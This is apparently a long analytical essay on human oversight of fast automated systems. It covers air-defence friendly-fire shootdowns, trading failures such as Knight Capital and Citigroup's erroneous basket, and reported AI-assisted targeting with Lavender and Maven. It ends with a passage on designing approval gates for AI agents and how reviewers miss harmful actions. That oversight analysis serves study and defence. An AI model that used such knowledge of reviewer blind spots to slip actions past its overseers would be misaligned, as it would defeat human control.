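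Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft. On the night of the shooting, Link 16 was down for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the ship fired. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, along with distractions among the crew. Observers on the ship also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.

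Wrongly believing that IFF equipment works can make a careful person badly overconfident. Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and none from missiles. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faults reduce the reply rate for friendly aircraft to 50%, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. After getting no reply, an officer who had put the chance of a missile at 5% should raise it to about 72% if the equipment works, but only to about 10% if it is faulty. An officer who wrongly trusts the equipment will therefore fire much more readily, even with the same acceptance threshold and as much time to think.

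The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the strike group. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. The ship took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis. The captain was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

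Time pressure probably made all this worse. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected, and Fortune (2024) reported that earlier Houthi attacks had left sailors only seconds to decide. The two missile launches came within about a minute, but the confusion lasted longer. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, even though someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

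U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a crew that failed to challenge the decision forcefully. It mentions high operational tempo only when discussing a different accident, in which a landing cable failed and a jet fell into the sea. Tempo here means the general pace of the ship's work, which can wear people out over months, not the seconds available for one decision.

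Some of the risk had built up well before that night. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency.

### Tempo and the other explanations

The table compares the four shootdowns.

| Case | Time to decide | What misled the crew | How the shot came about |
|---|---|---|---|
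| Vincennes, 1988 | Just under four minutes | Wrong reports of the airliner's movements | The captain decided to fire |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | No IFF reply and broad missile criteria | The crew fired in self-defence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | A false missile track | An order to make launchers ready (Hawley) or to fire (Central Command) |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear | Faulty IFF and the belief that friendly aircraft had landed | The captain decided to fire |

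In all four cases, people acted on a mistaken belief about what was in the sky. None of the accounts describes a crew that recognised a serious chance of hitting a friendly aircraft and accepted it because time was short. The failures look more like poor discrimination, made worse by deference to the machine. In some of the experiments on automated advice, such deference also increased under time pressure.

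A short decision window can still be a cause. In the Tornado case, a delay would probably have prevented the shot. But according to the British board, a working IFF reply would also have prevented it. Tighter criteria or a better picture of the airspace might have done so too. The board named eight contributory factors without ranking them, and only the one covering firing doctrine and training directly concerned speed. When removing any of several factors could have prevented an accident, it makes little sense to assign each one a share of the cause.

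Tempo may have had its largest effect long before anyone fired. The Defense Science Board described a largely automatic protocol and operators trained to trust the software, which would suit heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to study the losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had prepared its crews for a fast and continuous battle, but threats were rare and left little time to decide when they appeared.

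Better training might have helped crews use the little time they had. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew can't judge when to overrule it.

A later Army test of new Patriot software and a new command arrangement gives some support to the training explanation. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still far too common. Operators in a test have no reason to fear for their lives, so fear alone can't explain such errors. However, the test used a real crew with a complex new system and short deadlines, so it doesn't separate poor training from time pressure.

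### Hindsight and the missing holds

Investigators know how each case ended, so hindsight bias can make the right decision seem more obvious than it was. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of the bias. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

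The Gettysburg findings raise a similar problem. Investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information" available, but they also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain a clear one. Some of the information on the ship may never have reached him in a usable form.

Hawley's own explanation also deserves some caution, because he had argued for years against relying on automatic mode and describes the 2003 losses as incidents waiting to happen. He warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, so he didn't simply invent the explanation afterwards. But a general warning about automation can fit many accidents and doesn't establish what caused these two.

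Early reports can be wrong about who fired. In March 2026, U.S. Central Command announced that friendly fire in Kuwait had brought down three American F-15s, whose crews survived. Early reports blamed ground-based air defences, but later ones blamed a fighter pilot. Until investigators publish final findings, the incident cannot be used as evidence of how crews oversee automated air defences.

Even a perfect account of every shootdown would leave out the occasions when crews correctly held fire. Suppose Patriot had wrongly labelled friendly aircraft as missiles 100 times in 2003, and crews had fired on two of those occasions. They would have stopped 98% of the mistaken shots. If Patriot had made the error only twice and crews had fired both times, they would have stopped none. The public record would contain the same two losses in both cases.

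A few near misses are known. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 war. The Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it. In 2003, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. But it isn't clear whether the crews in these cases recognised a friendly aircraft, ran out of time or had another reason not to fire.

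Simulators could fill this gap, because instructors know which aircraft are friendly and can record every correct decision to hold fire. Instructors could show crews the same tracks with either ten seconds or a minute to decide, and tell half of the crews when IFF was unreliable. If extra time helped only the crews who knew about the fault, the main problem would be crews' beliefs about their equipment, and extra time alone would do little to prevent another shootdown like the Gettysburg's.

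## Investigations of automated trading failures

An air defence crew can usually decide about one missile at a time, but nobody approves single orders in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Trading "now occurs in microseconds", according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the American regulators of futures and stock markets. People set limits in advance, like rules of engagement, and watch totals. A position limit caps how much a firm can hold, a loss limit stops trading after a certain loss, and a message limit caps how many orders a program can send in a given time.

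If the computer enforces the limit, a faulty program stops there however fast it trades. If a person has to notice the fault and step in, then roughly

loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops the program.

A program that trades ten times as fast can lose ten times as much before the same person reacts, even though that person is no more willing to lose money.

### The Flash Crash, May 2010

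On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces an edited summary of the regulators' final report, explains that the group used an algorithm that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual orders with algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes for all 75,000 on 6 May.

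High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and later passed contracts rapidly among themselves. The heavier trading made the algorithm sell faster. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45 and soon afterwards fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, describes a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second, after which the exchange's computer automatically paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could cancel orders and enter most kinds of new ones, but the computer matched no orders. When trading resumed, the price rose almost 4% in three minutes.

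Duffy, who chaired the company that runs the exchange, credits the pause with helping the recovery. He points out that the stock market had no such pause and kept falling. But he had an interest in defending his exchange, and by his own account buyers had begun to return just before the pause. An end to the mutual fund group's selling doesn't explain the recovery either, because its algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it. The pause may well have given buyers time to return, but it's impossible to tell from one crash what would have happened without it.

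Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out why prices were falling. The fund group made its main decision earlier, when it chose an algorithm with no price limit in a market it could see was volatile. Cancelling the sale partway through would have left some of its shareholdings unprotected. The regulators don't mention in their summary whether anyone at the group considered this, so it is unclear from the summary whether the group accepted the risk of a crash or failed to foresee it.

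In the stock market, many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They worried about faulty data, their losses so far and whether exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some traded manually, but could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

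These people became more cautious when the market sped up. A firm that stopped trading lost some business, but so many stopped at once that some stocks had almost no buyers. As a result, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

The high-frequency programs seem to have behaved as usual. *The Flash Crash*, a study of futures trading records, found that high-frequency traders kept small holdings and traded heavily on 6 May, as they had on the previous three days. That fits programs following unchanged limits and doesn't suggest that the fast market made their owners bolder.

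### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and nobody checked the work. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order reactivated it. A later change had stopped the old code from registering when it had completed an order, so it kept trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

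In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person checking one trade per second without a break would need 46 days to check them all. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

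Knight had almost an hour and a half to stop this before the market opened. From 8:01, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the name of the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Holding back the new software that morning would have cost very little compared with what happened. The speed of trading had nothing to do with staff missing the warning.

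After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

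The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose that disconnecting a healthy system would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business, and that leaving a faulty one running for ten more minutes would have cost $100 million. By the threshold formula, staff should have disconnected it once they thought a serious fault was more than 5% likely. They knew something was wrong, so their delay could look to an outsider like a very high tolerance for risk.

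Confusion is a better explanation, because the staff who removed the working software had misunderstood the fault, and the slow screen may have hidden how much money was at stake. The SEC doesn't report that anyone compared the losses with the cost of disconnecting, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Time pressure may have contributed to the mistaken repair, but people who didn't know about the old code could have made the same mistake with more time.

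An enforced limit would have stopped the trading without anyone having to decide. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically after a certain loss. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

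### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup, a person did approve the trade. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a missing data feed helped to hide the mistake. The box the trader used to check the total multiplied the units by a default price of −1 instead of the real price of about $7,684, so it displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale.

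At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard limits, which traders couldn't override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft warnings, with one click. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking regulator, adds that the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the software couldn't calculate the total. A second pop-up displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

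The table shows what happened to the basket, in rounded figures.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion, partly because the algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen, and at 9:10, after several attempts, cancelled the orders. A European share index had fallen about 4% during the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

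Stopping at the first pop-up would have cost very little. If prices had moved 0.1% against Citigroup during the few minutes it took to re-enter the order, the loss on a $58 million sale would have been $58,000. If the alternative was a $48 million loss, the trader should have cancelled even at about a 1 in 830 chance of a serious mistake. Nobody would knowingly take that risk to save a few minutes, so the trader almost certainly failed to take in the $196 billion figure, having just seen the expected number elsewhere.

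The pop-ups had no time limit, so a short decision window doesn't explain the mistake, although the trader may have felt some pressure to sell quickly. Habit may explain more. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that traders may have learned to click through the pop-up because of its design. That resembles approval fatigue, but the effect would be hard to measure because Citigroup's auditors had found in 2020 that managers weren't monitoring which warnings traders overrode.

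The people monitoring for such mistakes also missed this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't pass them on. Staff there phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, not realising that their own bank was selling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

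A hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have blocked every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none until 11 days after the mistake, when Citigroup set one at $4 billion.

### Limits that loosen over time

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the mistaken sale more than two years later. The control suspended only eight of the orders that morning, and the FCA concluded that the old limit would have suspended more. In effect, Citigroup accepted more risk in 2022 because of a decision made for the market conditions of 2020, and the trader may not have known about that decision.

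Traders can also change limits themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum trade size in another system about 985 times without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. This shows that a firm can lose track of how much risk its limits allow. It isn't evidence that traders were generally trying to take more risk, because only 31 of the changes raised the maximum.

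Firms can also disable a control by accident. In early 2021, Citigroup turned off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug turned off its protection against repeated orders. That May, its system began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's staff first sought approval from the trading desk and had stopped the orders by 2:45. By then the system had sent more than a million. If the rate was steady, about 650,000 of them came after the exchange noticed.

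### Traders' hormones

Fast markets might also affect the people who set the limits and watch the totals. The best-known evidence comes from studies of hormones. For *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor*, Coates and Herbert (2008) took saliva samples from 17 male traders twice a day for eight working days. Traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose when their results varied more and when the market was more volatile.

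Profit doesn't measure risk taking, and a study that only observes traders can't show that testosterone caused their profits. With only 17 traders, the estimates are also uncertain.

In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014) gave 36 volunteers hydrocortisone to raise their cortisol by about 69% over eight days, and compared the volunteers' choices between gambles with their choices on a placebo. The volunteers became more averse to risk after days of raised cortisol, but the first increase had little effect.

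Neither study varied the speed of a machine. A volatile market can raise cortisol whether computers or people do the trading. The change in risk taking took days to appear, so it can't explain a click on a pop-up or why firms withdrew from the market within minutes in 2010. If a fast market kept traders stressed for weeks, the experiment by Kandasamy and colleagues suggests they would accept less risk.

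Experiments in which people trade alongside algorithms come closer to the question of speed. Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues (2012), in *Too Fast Too Furious*, had people trade with software agents that ran at different speeds, and found that faster agents could make the market less efficient. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (2018), Farjam and Kirchkamp found that price bubbles were smaller when people merely expected algorithms to be trading. But these studies measured how the market performed, and participants didn't have to supervise an algorithm and decide when to stop it.

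### Whether pauses help

Exchanges can slow everyone down with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price movement. The US had one for the whole market during the 2010 Flash Crash, but at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell just under 10%. After the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any of the larger stocks whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

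A trading halt may be long enough for software to reset but too short for people to understand what has happened. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second futures pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

Pausing trading in one market can also move the selling to others. Duffy complained that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares during the Flash Crash, orders went to electronic markets with fewer buyers, which made the falls worse. He was speaking for a rival type of market, but the regulators also warn in their summary that a crisis can develop if many traders withdraw at once.

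Critics also worry about the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck with their shares, which makes the halt more likely. China's experience in January 2016 fits this pattern. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both days when prices reached the first threshold, they reached the second within minutes of trading resuming, and regulators suspended the system after four days. But prices had already been falling for other reasons, so the circuit breaker may not have caused all of the rush to sell.

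The American experience in March 2020 was better. Market-wide halts of 15 minutes took effect on four days, and an industry working group later concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges that operate the halts took part in that review, and nobody could observe how the same days would have gone without halts. Pauses seem most useful when prices have moved because of a fault or a temporary shortage of buyers, since these problems can be resolved in a few minutes. They help little when prices fall on bad news that turns out to be true.

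### Rules that require limits

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight, which settled for $12 million, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule (SEC, 2013).

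The European Union's MiFID II rules, which the FCA summarises in its Citigroup notice, also require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. Firms must monitor trading in real time and have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once. The kill functionality shortens the time between deciding to stop and stopping, but it doesn't help people who haven't noticed the problem, like the Citigroup staff who were searching the news for an explanation.

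Recent checks suggest that most firms have the required limits but some manage them poorly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many enforced them on a server that orders had to pass through. But some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

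The FCA based its review on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings. These are reasonable evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence that they would stop an unexpected fault. Knight's compliance department had also concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the market access rule. It had listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned.

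## Reports on AI-assisted target selection in war

Armies, like trading firms, set limits in advance, including one on how many civilian deaths an officer may risk in a single strike. Journalists have reported that computers helped armies choose targets much faster than before in two recent wars. They also reported that the Israeli military had raised the permitted number of deaths in Gaza, and that a huge opening attack in Iran left little time to check each target.

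### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, describes an Israeli system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers identified only by initials, said that early in the war, officers could adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

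They also said that the military let them risk killing 15 or 20 civilians to hit one junior militant, and more than 100 to hit a senior commander.

The 10% figure comes from a sample of several hundred names that intelligence staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war, before the army approved wide use of the lists. If they checked 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%. The figure also covers only whether a person belonged to Hamas, so it leaves out strikes on a house that the target had already left.

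A 20-second check of a target's sex can catch a mistake only when the person marked is a woman. An officer who checked nothing else could not have detected most of Lavender's errors. The army had in effect accepted a one-in-ten chance of bombing the wrong person when it approved the lists, so this part of the risk was a limit set in advance.

If the testimony is accurate, the short checks look more like a policy than the result of a time shortage caused by the machine's pace. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, the checks would have taken 26 officers about a month, which a large army could surely manage. Officers may have had less time once they had located someone, but they could have checked the person's identity beforehand.

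The Israeli military disputed the account in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

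The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't establish how long the examination took, and six officers' accounts can't establish what happened in every unit. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

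### The order of 7 October

Later reporting supports the claim about permitted deaths. In December 2024, The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select targets, according to Gulf Daily News. It found that the military had given mid-ranking officers the authority to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, the air force could generally strike only if it expected no civilian casualties, The Jerusalem Post reports. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October 2023 but said its forces had consistently acted lawfully, according to Country News. Its acknowledgement does not confirm every number in the investigation.

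The order allowing 20 deaths went out at 1 p.m. on 7 October, within hours of the Hamas attack, and took effect at once, according to the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds (2024). The army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks later, so a stream of names from Lavender can't have gradually made officers less cautious until they accepted that number.

The same order let officers strike thousands of militants and sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars, so it raised both the pace of strikes and the amount of harm permitted. The most obvious cause of both increases is the Hamas attack, which killed about 1,200 people. Commanders may still have loosened the rules partly because they knew their software could supply many targets, and the timing doesn't rule this out. But that would be a decision to make full use of fast software, which is different from a hurried overseer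 becoming more tolerant of harm.

The military also struck with less intelligence on each target than in earlier conflicts and used disputed methods to estimate the risk to civilians, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. An officer who underestimates how many people are in a building can kill 40 civilians in a strike approved under a limit of 20.

### The same toll at a faster pace

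Even if tempo didn't cause the new limit, it multiplied the limit's effect. The table shows the most civilian deaths officers could knowingly risk in a day. The lower limit of five is hypothetical.

| Permitted deaths per strike | 10 strikes a day | 100 strikes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Raising the limit from five to 20 civilian deaths per strike adds 150 permitted deaths a day at the slow pace and 1,500 at the fast one. These figures are maximums rather than predictions, since many strikes would put fewer civilians at risk. An officer who approves each strike under the same rule is equally tolerant of harm at either pace.

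A limit on the daily total, by contrast, would force officers to become stricter about each strike as the pace rose. With a limit of 500 civilians a day, they could use the full allowance of 20 in only 25 strikes. At 100 strikes a day, they would have to keep the average to five. An order of 8 October set such a limit at 500, according to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation. The military later removed it, Dawn reports.

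Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes how the investigation used the group's data to trace the effect of the new rules. Airwars, which monitors civilian deaths in war, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. The count is strong evidence of a deadly campaign, but it can't show how much the higher limit contributed to the deaths, as opposed to the larger number of strikes or the weaker intelligence.

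### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts intelligence from many sources on one map, labels possible targets and suggests weapons to use against them. A user can pick a target and order the strike in the same program. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. (Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language model at the time. Public reports don't establish what part, if any, it played in choosing targets.)

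In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it gives no error rates. If 20 people worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, compared with 48 hours for a team of 2,000. The number of people who checked the targets in Iran is not public, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war.

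On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. (Counts vary, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.)

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Members of Congress demanded the full findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon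 would withhold the findings until after the November elections.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account, which officials involved in the review gave to Bloomberg. According to the officials, American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day.

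Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar false belief about their IFF equipment. Suppose one record in 20 is outdated, and a user thinks the software flags 90% of those. The user would then estimate a risk of about 0.5% that an unflagged record is outdated, but if the software flags none, the real risk is 5%.

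Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data. Both this and the officials' account could be true, since people can rely too much on a program that works as designed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people and outdated data. After the strike, Palantir added features that check for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. This suggests the software could have done more, but not that it malfunctioned.

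Everyone in this dispute has an interest in what gets blamed. Officials may prefer to blame a contractor's program or a rushed schedule, and Palantir has a product to defend. Because the officials are anonymous and the review is secret, outsiders can't check how much weight investigators gave to each failure.

### Whether more time would have saved the school

The officials said that striking 1,000 targets in a day left less time for further confirmation. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who also blames very short review windows and thinks they make mistakes inevitable.

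Reviewers could have checked the school weeks before the strike, because its location was fixed and the United States chose when to start the war. Five minutes might have been enough, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm once had ten people, who could have done this in little more than one working day. By the time of the strike the team had one person, who would have needed more than ten working days. No member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

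Extra time also helps only if people use it to ask the right question. Semafor notes that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified existing failures.

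A stricter limit on civilian deaths might not have saved the school either. Planners who think a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard may expect few or no civilian deaths, so the strike would fall within even a very low limit. According to the officials, the main failure was poor discrimination between civilian and military targets, and deference to Maven made it worse.

United Nations investigators went further in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. They wrote that it was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. If they are right, the Minab attack is closer to a case of real tolerance for harm than any of the air defence shootdowns. But their finding concerns the United States, not one officer's state of mind. A government can knowingly run a risk by removing checks even if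 the person who approves the strike sees no sign of danger. Torpey's summary of the finding also doesn't connect the awareness of risk to the pace of the attack.

### Comparisons that are missing

Neither war included a slow campaign to compare with the fast one, but the Pentagon could compare its first day of strikes with later days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, a third of the first day's pace. If speed caused errors, a larger share of the first day's targets than of later ones should have turned out to be civilian. However, later targets may have been different, since the American commander had reportedly said by July that the list was mostly exhausted. As with the air defence shootdowns, the comparison would also need the proposals that reviewers rejected.

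In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played drone operators. They saw pictures of enemies and civilians for under a second each, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, but reverses in 60% of disagreements, would end up right in only 46% of them.

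The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues is good evidence that people can defer to a machine even about killing. But the volunteers had very little information, which makes deference more reasonable, and nobody really died. The experiment also didn't compare short and long decision windows or vary the number of civilians at risk. No published experiment with AI advice seems to have varied both, with either officers or students.

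A military college could test whether time pressure changes risk tolerance by giving officers the same strike proposals with either 20 seconds or ten minutes to review each. Some proposals would rest on outdated records, and the rest would be accurate but carry different expected death tolls. If the hurried officers approved more of the outdated proposals but accepted the same death tolls as officers given ten minutes, the time pressure would have made them worse at spotting outdated information without changing their risk tolerance.

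## Designing oversight for fast AI agents

A change to oversight helps only if it addresses how harm gets through. More time may help a hurried reviewer who could recognise the danger, but it does little for one whose screen shows only a file name. Someone who approves requests because every delay holds up work needs a way to pause that is less disruptive.

### Pausing only before irreversible actions

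An agent can work freely while its mistakes are easy to undo and wait for approval when they aren't. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version in which the system blocks any action on a forbidden list, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

Asking reviewers to approve only irreversible actions mainly improves discrimination, because they have longer for each request. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and 0.8% of them are irreversible, which is Anthropic's estimate for agents that use its API. A reviewer who has to approve everything gets six seconds per action, while one who sees only the irreversible actions gets about five requests an hour, or one every 12 minutes.

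Harmful actions also make up a larger share of the queue. If one action in a thousand is harmful, and all the harmful ones are irreversible, then one in eight requests that reach the reviewer is harmful. That should help, since people miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare. But the benefit isn't guaranteed, because people in Yan's experiment who saw a shorter, more suspicious list of requests approved slightly more overreach.

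This design fails when it sorts actions poorly. If the categories are too coarse, the system stops safe work, and if they are too fine, someone has to keep maintaining them. Some harm also comes from several actions together rather than any single one. Hossain and colleagues point out that judging an action may require information from outside it, such as how the agent made the file it is about to send.

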